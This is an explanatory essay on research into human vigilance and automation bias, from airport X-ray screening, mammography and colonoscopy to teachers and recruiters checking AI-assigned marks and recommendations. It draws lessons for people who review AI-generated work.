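Haste alone does not explain the misses. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People's criterion for reporting a threat shifted, so they raised more false alarms, the reverse of what happens with rare targets. But they did not give their very frequent "threat" answers any faster.

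It is harder to tell whether sensitivity also changes. The usual measure, d′, assumes that screeners' suspicion varies as much across harmless bags as across bags with threats, and it can mislead when that assumption is false. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) cites several studies in which suspicion varied less across harmless bags, with a standard deviation about 0.6 times that for bags with threats.

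Suppose a screener catches 80% of threats and raises an alarm for 20% of harmless bags. The screener then starts requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and false alarms fall to 5%. With a ratio of 0.6, hits fall to 64%. The calculated d′ rises from 1.68 to 2.00, even though the screener is no better at telling threats from harmless objects. An alternative measure, dₐ, allows for the unequal spread and stays at 1.63. Buser's own experiment, which varied how common the targets were, supports using dₐ for baggage screening. An employer who relied on d′ could similarly conclude that people reviewing an AI's work had improved when they had only started raising fewer objections.

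Feedback may also determine whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) asked people to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T on either 80% or 20% of trials. With feedback after every trial, people missed more Ts when they were less common. Without feedback, misses did not reliably change and false alarms increased. Cox suggests that people without feedback may worry that they are missing targets.

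If this applied to AI review, reviewers might object too often. But one target in five is still common, and the TSA officers missed more targets when targets were rare and they got no feedback. That comparison is imperfect too, because the officers did get feedback when targets were common. At work, screeners may learn that a bag they sent for a second search was harmless, but they don't learn about a threat they let through. This lopsided feedback would encourage them to send fewer bags for a second search.

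### How threat image projection works

Many airports use threat image projection, which makes threats appear more often than passengers really carry them. It works as follows:

1. The software selects an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat from a library. It chooses a position and orientation for the threat in the image of a real passenger's bag.
2. It merges the two images. To make the colour and brightness realistic, it has to account for the materials and density of the objects that overlap.
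3. The screener sees the result among ordinary bags and decides whether to reject it. The system does this to about 1–4% of images.
4. If the screener rejects the bag, a message immediately explains that the threat was fictional. After a miss, the system typically reports the miss and shows where the threat was. The screener still has to judge the real bag.
5. The system records the answer, and the airport calculates the share of planted threats that each screener caught.

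At many European airports, a screener whose score falls below the minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to screening. The United States also uses scores to decide who needs more training.

Threat image projection could help by measuring screeners' performance, giving them feedback, and making threats seem more common. The evidence for each differs.

### Planted threats as a measurement

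A score based on a few planted threats depends heavily on luck. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. A screener with a true hit rate of 88% would have about a 21% chance of scoring at or below a hypothetical pass mark of 80% with 20 planted threats, but less than a 2% chance with 100.

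Buser's analysis of a large set of airport data supports a similar number. Each screener had to be tested on about 100 planted threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for a usable test. If 2% of images contain a planted threat, a screener has to inspect 5,000 images to see 100 threats. At the same rate, an office worker who checks 50 AI-written letters a day would need 100 working days.

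Reliable scores could still measure the wrong skill if screeners learn to spot signs of a badly merged image instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a threat that seemed to pass through a shoe heel, and that 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Altogether, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems.

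Most of the problems were in images that showed a threat among loose items in a tray. Screeners found fault with 65% of those images, but only 8% of the images with threats inside bags. They described only 14% of all images as generally artificial, so they may not notice many of the flaws during ordinary work.

A better check is to compare the scores with results from covert tests, in which somebody carries a real test weapon through the checkpoint. Buser made this comparison and concluded that planted threats can provide a valid measure of real threat detection. This supports using the scores, but a hit rate alone doesn't measure how many harmless bags a screener rejects, and a screener can raise it simply by rejecting more bags. Airports need to look at both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and so would an office that planted errors in AI output.

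### Planted threats as a remedy

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested in four experiments whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter among similar letters. In the first experiment, they got no feedback on the 250 real trials, 10% of which contained a target. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback helped them find more of the real targets, without noticeably more false alarms.

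The fourth experiment separated the effect of feedback from the effect of how common targets seemed. Some students received feedback on planted targets, while others could not distinguish them from real ones. Planting helped both groups, with no significant difference in benefit, so making targets seem more common appears to be enough to help. The group with feedback found 75% of real targets overall, compared with 68% for the other group. But this gap did not depend significantly on whether a block of trials contained planted targets, so it may partly reflect differences between the students in the two groups.

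The benefit was limited to the type of target planted. In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding real Ts but not real Os, and the reverse was true when every planted target was an O. The third experiment tracked students' eye movements and found that they looked first at objects resembling the most frequently planted targets, but did not inspect more objects overall.

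Airports also plant far fewer targets than Becker and colleagues did in their first experiment, where planting raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. Threat image projection raises the share from almost zero to between 1% and 4%. At 1%, Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of tools. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used the system detected more threats than those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, which outsiders cannot easily check because the United States restricts access to its data.

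Other attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe's group tried, including having people respond more slowly or search in pairs. The only one that helped was showing short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found no benefit from showing people where they had looked. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

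Offices that plant errors in AI output should therefore choose ones that resemble the errors they most want to catch. If they plant only misspelled names and broken links, those are probably what reviewers will get better at finding. Offices also need a way to remove planted errors that reviewers miss. A fictional gun exists only on the screener's monitor, but a planted defect in a billing function could charge real customers. Offices could also base reviewers' pay on how well they catch planted errors.

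### Breaks and the 20-minute rule

European rules limit continuous inspection of X-ray images to 20 minutes, after which the screener must take a 10-minute break or do another job at the checkpoint. Buser thinks the rule probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, since there was little evidence from baggage screening itself.

Buser and colleagues had screeners inspect images in a laboratory for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, while the other worked without stopping. Performance did not decline in either group, and the breaks made no difference to it. The screeners' criterion, meaning how readily they reported a threat, shifted over time, and the longer work may have caused them more distress.

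A four-month field study then followed screeners at a European airport who worked in a remote room in sessions of up to 60 minutes. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. They also became faster and rejected fewer bags as the session went on. Buser describes this as greater efficiency, but it may also mean they became less willing to flag bags.

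Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The field results support some flexibility in session length, but how long screeners worked varied widely. If those who tired quickly stopped early, the longest sessions came mainly from people who coped well.

Screeners may have held up better than Mackworth's participants because they had longer to spot each target. Mackworth's clock hand jumped in an instant, so anyone who looked away missed it. An X-ray image stays in view until the screener makes a decision, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out for screening work generally. A screener whose attention lapses may lose a few seconds but still find the target. An AI-written report also stays in view, so an employer worried about tired reviewers might do more good by limiting how many reports they must read each hour than by scheduling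 a break every 20 minutes.

### What practice teaches

Objects often look very different in an X-ray image than they do on a table, so screeners have to learn to recognize them. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need both initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and keep a high level of detection. International regulations require both.

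This training improves recognition more than search. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues gave volunteers five sessions of practice at finding knives in X-rayed bags. The volunteers became faster and more sensitive, but eye tracking showed that the whole gain in sensitivity came from recognising knives better, not from scanning bags more effectively, so this practice cannot help someone who stops searching before looking at the knife.

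The improvement also transferred poorly to unfamiliar targets. According to innovations report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, Kramer's 16 volunteers lost their improvement when new images contained knives of different sizes. The volunteers were not professional screeners, but the result agrees with Becker and colleagues' finding that planted targets mainly help people detect similar targets.

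Another approach is to teach people what harmless objects look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* trained novices to recognise 14 categories of permitted items. In four experiments, they could search effectively by ruling out familiar objects and concentrating on what remained. This approach is attractive when nobody can list all the possible threats. It may suit AI review less well, because a subtle error often looks like correct output.

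### When the screener has an AI aid

Some airports use software that marks parts of an X-ray image that may contain explosives. The screener has to search the image and judge the software's marks. If the software fails to mark a threat, the screener can miss the threat too, and so not notice the software's error.

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, studied this arrangement in five online experiments. Participants looked for a T among ten letters on a cloudy background. In the first two experiments, 60% of the images contained a T. The 37 people in the first experiment worked without help and found about 74% of the Ts.

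In the second, 208 people saw a blue box around any letter that a simulated AI system had identified as a T. The researchers set the system's accuracy between 50% and 95% and told participants it could be wrong. When the system was right, participants were nearly always right too, and their overall accuracy rose with the system's.

They did much worse when the system missed a T and showed no box. They were less likely to find that T than people in the first experiment who worked without help. These were omission errors of the kind Mosier and colleagues described.

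Participants caught the system's false alarms more easily, because they only had to check whether the letter in the box was a T. But they caught fewer of them when the system was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. This suggests they had stopped checking even the easy cases, although each person in the 95% group saw only two false alarms of this kind.

The better system, which was 95% accurate, was still worth using. Each person saw 72 Ts and would miss about 19 without help. The system left only four unmarked, so someone who found every marked T but overlooked those four would still miss far fewer than someone working alone.

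When the system was 50% accurate, participants who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Overestimating the system may have led participants to check less carefully, but participants who checked less would also have noticed fewer errors and formed a better opinion of the system.

In the third experiment, some of the 587 participants used a system that made only one type of error. Missed targets were still harder to catch than false alarms, even when every error was a miss.

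The last two experiments tried different instructions. Telling people that it was especially important to classify images without a T correctly helped them catch the Ts that the system had missed. Matzen and colleagues report that warning people about particular types of system error had very little effect. The weak effect of warnings fits older evidence that instructions do not prevent automation bias, but the two results together suggest that emphasising people's own task may work better than warning them about the machine.

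Matzen and colleagues assigned the simulated system's errors themselves, so it did not fail more often on images that people found difficult. A real system may well fail more often on those images. If both the software and the screener have trouble distinguishing an explosive from a block of cheese, the screener will be least able to help when the software fails.

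## Breast screening and colonoscopy: errors that surface months or years later

When a radiologist reads a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and calls a healthy woman back, further tests usually reveal the false alarm within weeks. If the radiologist misses a cancer, the error goes unnoticed until the woman finds a lump or attends her next screening, perhaps two years later, by which time the radiologist has read thousands of other images.

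Doctors call a cancer found between screening rounds an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Among women screened in the usual way, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, 1.76 in every 1,000 had an interval cancer. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will read about nine from women who later turn out to have an interval cancer. Even if the hospital reports all nine back, the radiologist will learn very little from so few cases, which are also ambiguous because some of the tumours will have been invisible at the time and a second radiologist will have passed the same images.

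The delay can be longer in colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, which are growths that can slowly turn into cancer. Nobody knows at the time which adenomas the doctor missed. Hospitals therefore track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. Doctors can learn their rate within months, but they can't use it to identify the patients whose adenomas they missed.

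### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published *Automation bias in mammography*, an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that each mammogram came with a simulated suggestion for its rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

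| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, experience made hardly any difference. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as inexperienced ones, but still made commission errors in more than half of their ratings.

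The percentages compare ratings made with right suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images without any suggestion. Some of the 12 mammograms may just have been hard to rate. The simulated system also made mistakes far more often than one would expect from a product in clinical use.

In a 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 scans twice, once alone and once with an AI system that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when they saw the marks. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable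 both times.

Experience helped in both experiments, but in the second it seems to have protected readers completely. The task may explain some of this difference. A reader who knows what normal arteries look like can examine the spot a false mark points to and dismiss it, whereas a wrong BI-RADS rating applies to the whole image and gives the reader no particular place to look. The sample was also small, with only 30 readings behind each percentage.

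Experiments of this kind usually include far more disease than a clinic sees. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a study of breast radiologists, used one cancer for every healthy case. In real screening, the prevalence effect adds to any harm a misleading AI does.

### Three tests of a warning

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Older evidence on such warnings is discouraging, but Vicente and Matute (2026) got more mixed results in three experiments with students and online volunteers, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*.

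The participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples as positive or negative. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same close split between the colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

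In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. In the second, everyone read that such systems can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI is not infallible and that systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

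The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equal or nearly equal subgroups.

| Experiment | What people read about errors | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
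| 1 | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI in either part | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the first experiment only weakly supports this. People who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted part. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

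The best case for a warning comes from the second experiment, where it cut errors by nearly half. When Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Both assisted groups made at least eight times as many errors on these samples as people working alone. After the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while the unwarned group did. The warning may have reduced the inherited bias, as Vicente and Matute infer from this, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

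Some bias remained. The second part included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of these in the direction of the AI's usual mistake, while unwarned participants did so for 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The messages had no significant effect on how participants classified these samples in the first experiment either. In the third, people who had worked with the AI were more biased toward its usual mistake than people who had not.

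Ignorance of the error rate can't explain much of this. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the assisted participants said they had noticed mistakes, and they put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 16.7%. They still followed it on the close cases. They had little to learn from a message about how often the AI fails. Telling them which samples it gets wrong might help more, though Matzen and colleagues' warnings about particular types of error had very little effect.

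The task was also so easy that people hardly needed help. This makes the result more striking, since the AI caused nearly all of the errors, but a radiologist with a difficult image has a better reason to defer to a good system. The third experiment took about 13 minutes, too short to show whether an inherited bias lasts until the next day.

### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws on months of evidence from four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the endoscopist's screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

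Budzyń and colleagues looked back at unaided colonoscopies from about three months before and after the system was introduced. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

Before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancers in six patients before and eight after, though these numbers are too small to conclude much from.

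This looks like the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. But Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could also have lowered detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but included more men, who are more likely to have them. The adjustment should account for those differences, but not for any that nobody recorded.

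Workload is the most obvious alternative explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The real rise was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre.

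The AI-assisted colonoscopies provide another reason for doubt. According to Healthcare in Europe (2025), doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% before the system arrived. If the doctors had only become worse at searching alone, the AI should have made up for at least some of that. Workload or a different mix of patients could have reduced detection on all days. Or doctors could have searched less carefully whether the system was on or off, with the system only partly compensating. The samples are too small to distinguish these explanations, since chance could account for the gap between 25.3% and either of the other two rates.

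van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest calling the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and direct their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel wall. In their view this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend periods of work with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

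Separate audits are a good idea, because a hospital that looks only at its overall detection rate could miss a decline like the Polish one. The case for working with the AI off is less clear, because the Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it after the first 100, and their unaided detection still seems to have fallen. If the fall was real, ordinary unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and doctors may need practice in which somebody shows them what they missed.

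In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials. They also suggested that existing trials may overstate AI's benefit. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, but doctors in the unaided arms of such trials may have become worse at finding adenomas through using AI on other patients. If they had declined as much as the Polish doctors seemed to, most of the apparent benefit would disappear.

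### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 endoscopists in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

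Among seven inexperienced doctors, that share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the first and last phases were practically the same. Six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant. Three of the six did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse.

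Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile them. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the system's marks may keep doing so when the AI is off. That would be a habit more than a lost ability, and it might be much easier to correct.

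The Norwegian trial does not rule out a smaller lasting loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, compared with an estimated fall of 31% in Poland. The AI also did not measurably help these doctors while it was on. If they were ignoring it, as some experienced doctors do, they had no reason to lose skill. Several inexperienced doctors did only a handful of colonoscopies in the last phase, and about 17 months of further practice between the first and last phases could have hidden a decline in the inexperienced group.

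Practice also makes it harder to interpret a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not fall after AI was introduced and the better detectors continued to improve. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI got better results in later work, but this retrospective study included only six endoscopists, too few to be conclusive.

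Firmer evidence of skill loss would require researchers to randomise doctors instead of patients. Half the doctors would use AI for several months while the other half worked without it in the same clinics, and all would do some unaided colonoscopies before, during and after. A busy winter or a younger group of patients would affect both halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group at each stage being compared, and more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. Researchers could also test everyone on the same recorded examinations with known polyps, which would remove differences between patients. Following the doctors after they stopped using AI would show whether any loss lasted.

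### Using the AI to decide who reads what

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

Fewer readings did not lead to noticeably more missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, or roughly 82 and 93 women. The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

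ecancer reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish that. The same interval is compatible with a fall of 35% and with a rise of 18%.

Earlier analyses of MASAI, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), found that AI reduced the screen-reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%. In the final results, screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (sensitivity). In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer (specificity).

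Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from additional cancers found at screening, rather than from a fall in interval cancers. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have gone undetected until the next screening round, so finding them earlier may well have helped. Some might never have caused any trouble. The numbers of cancers at the next round would help to separate these possibilities.

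Even with these reservations, MASAI is better evidence for a way of working with AI than any of the reader experiments, because it followed real patients until their missed cancers had time to appear. This follow-up meant that the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026, about three years after the last women joined in December 2022.

The arrangement avoids much of what makes monitoring difficult. The radiologists looked for cancer, as they had trained to do, rather than checking how the AI sorted the mammograms. At least one of them read every woman's images, so if the AI gave a cancer too low a score, the woman lost the second reading but still had the first. When a person only approves an AI's verdicts, a wrong verdict may leave that person with no reason to look closely.

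Sorting by risk also means that two readers see more of the cancers. The 44% cut in workload means that most mammograms got only one reader, and if the risk scores predict cancer at all, it is even rarer among those mammograms than in screening as a whole. A radiologist who knows this could become less inclined to suspect cancer in them, and no second reader would be there to catch a missed case.

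The trial also did not remove the danger that Dratsch and colleagues had studied. The radiologists still saw the AI's marks, and some may have overlooked a tumour because the system had not marked it. MASAI can't show how often that happened, because it measured the combined effect of the sorting, the marks and the radiologists' own judgement. It does show that any harm from the marks was too small to push the interval cancer rate above the trial's limit. This check is possible in breast screening because doctors eventually diagnose most of the cancers it misses, and Swedish researchers could match those diagnoses to the original mammograms.

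## Recruiters and teachers: checking scores that nobody verifies

Usually nobody discovers a wrong grade, whereas doctors eventually diagnose most of the cancers that screening misses. A 6 out of 10 for an essay that deserves an 8 looks like an ordinary mark, and even if it keeps the student out of a course, the teacher gets no later sign of the mistake.

Employers have a similar problem. They can learn that they overrated someone they hired, but not that they underrated someone they rejected, because they never see rejected applicants at work. In schools, by contrast, underrating is easier to discover than overrating, because students may protest a mark that is too low but have little reason to protest one that is too high.

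Unverified scores are a problem for researchers too, since they can't count a reviewer's mistakes without knowing the right answer. The two main experiments on teachers and recruiters used tasks with right answers, which made the tasks less like ordinary marking and hiring.

### Harsh marks with an AI label

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark that somebody else had supposedly given. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with its five answers labelled correct or incorrect and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had either four correct answers, which made the proposed mark too harsh because the fair mark was 8, or one correct answer, which made it too lenient because the fair mark was 2.

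About half the teachers in each group read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had. Everyone then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues measured the grading fairness gap, the distance between that mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
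|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's best-known result, that the AI label made the gap 22% larger, applies only to harsh marks. The 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38, the average gap among teachers who thought a colleague had given the same harsh mark. It doesn't mean that teachers corrected 22% fewer marks. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%. The adjustment accounts for factors such as the teacher's subject, county and age. Because it raises the estimate by half, I trust the direction of the effect more than its exact size.

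Under either label, teachers left much of the error in place, even though they could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. The average remaining gap was nearly half the size of the original error when a colleague had supposedly been too harsh, and nearly two-thirds when a colleague had supposedly been too lenient. Teachers corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them. Some of this leniency may have been deliberate, as a teacher may think that 2 out of 10 would only discourage a student, but kindness can't explain why teachers also left harsh marks too low.

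The confidence interval for lenient marks includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both together, the label's effect differed significantly between the two scenarios.

After grading, teachers rated the colleague or AI system on its intent, ability, responsibility and fairness, and on how well they understood its reasons. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the result: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

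That may be right, but the survey is weak evidence for it. A teacher who had just let a harsh mark stand had a reason to rate its source highly. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the ratings. Its explanation requires teachers to have thought the AI more able than a colleague when the mark was harsh, but elsewhere it reports that they rated the AI's ability lower in both scenarios. If so, faith in the AI's ability can't be why they deferred to it more. Goulas and colleagues call the evidence on causes suggestive.

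A long run of good performance can't be the cause either, because each teacher saw only one mark and had no experience of the system. Disapproving of AI grading evidently doesn't make people check it well, since these teachers, on average, disapproved of it. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average rating was −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for its ethical acceptability.

The label had its clearest effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as a warning about early adopters. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those of their counterparts, so we can't yet conclude that younger or more confident teachers make worse reviewers.

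The error was also easy to see, so the study tested deference more than detection. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss a visible mistake are even less likely to notice a subtle one. They are probably right, but the label might matter more or less with a real essay, where teachers have no checklist and must form their own opinion. The survey took about seven minutes, and no student's grade depended on it.

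### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua claimed that a better AI can make the person working with it perform worse. For the experiment, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. He expected that a more accurate AI would give people less reason to make an effort.

The recruiters chose which applicants to interview for a software job, judging them only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which applicants were above the required level. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

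The recruiters judged the first four applications without AI. After that, one group continued without it, while the others received recommendations from systems that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. For the next eight applications, everyone learned after each decision whether it was right. The last 32 came without feedback, and the main results use only these. The 75% and 85% systems came from algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. These algorithms predicted maths ability from survey data and were very different from today's language models.

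The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI. The last column combines accuracy with confidence, so a correct decision scores more if the recruiter was sure of it.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 | 7.08 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 7.37 |
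| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 7.16 |
| More than 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also clicked on slightly more sections of each application, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Dell'Acqua concluded that people with the better AI paid less attention, and that firms may sometimes get better results from a worse one.

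Collins (2024), in a critical blog post titled *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that accuracy hardly differed between these groups, and his figures match the paper's. The 75% system's advantage was one percentage point (p = 0.52), so a gap at least this large would be quite common even if the two systems had the same effect. The evidence for a difference comes from the confidence-weighted score, where the p-value was 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments. Collins believed that the preregistration, the plan filed before the experiment, had emphasised that score, but he couldn't check because the plan was not public. Dell'Acqua's paper describes both measures as preregistered.

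Collins also objected that the groups received different descriptions as well as different systems. Recruiters with the 85% system read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% system read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspected that the words had more effect than the percentages. The practice round probably didn't help people tell the systems apart, since on average the worse system would make two mistakes in eight applications and the better one 1.2. If the wording caused the difference in effort, a firm could keep its better AI and describe it more modestly.

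He wanted somebody to repeat the experiment with the descriptions and systems mixed. He predicted that the difference in accuracy would disappear, but thought the difference in time was more likely to remain. It isn't clear whether anyone has done this. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where Dell'Acqua was a postdoctoral fellow, now lists the paper among its foundational research.

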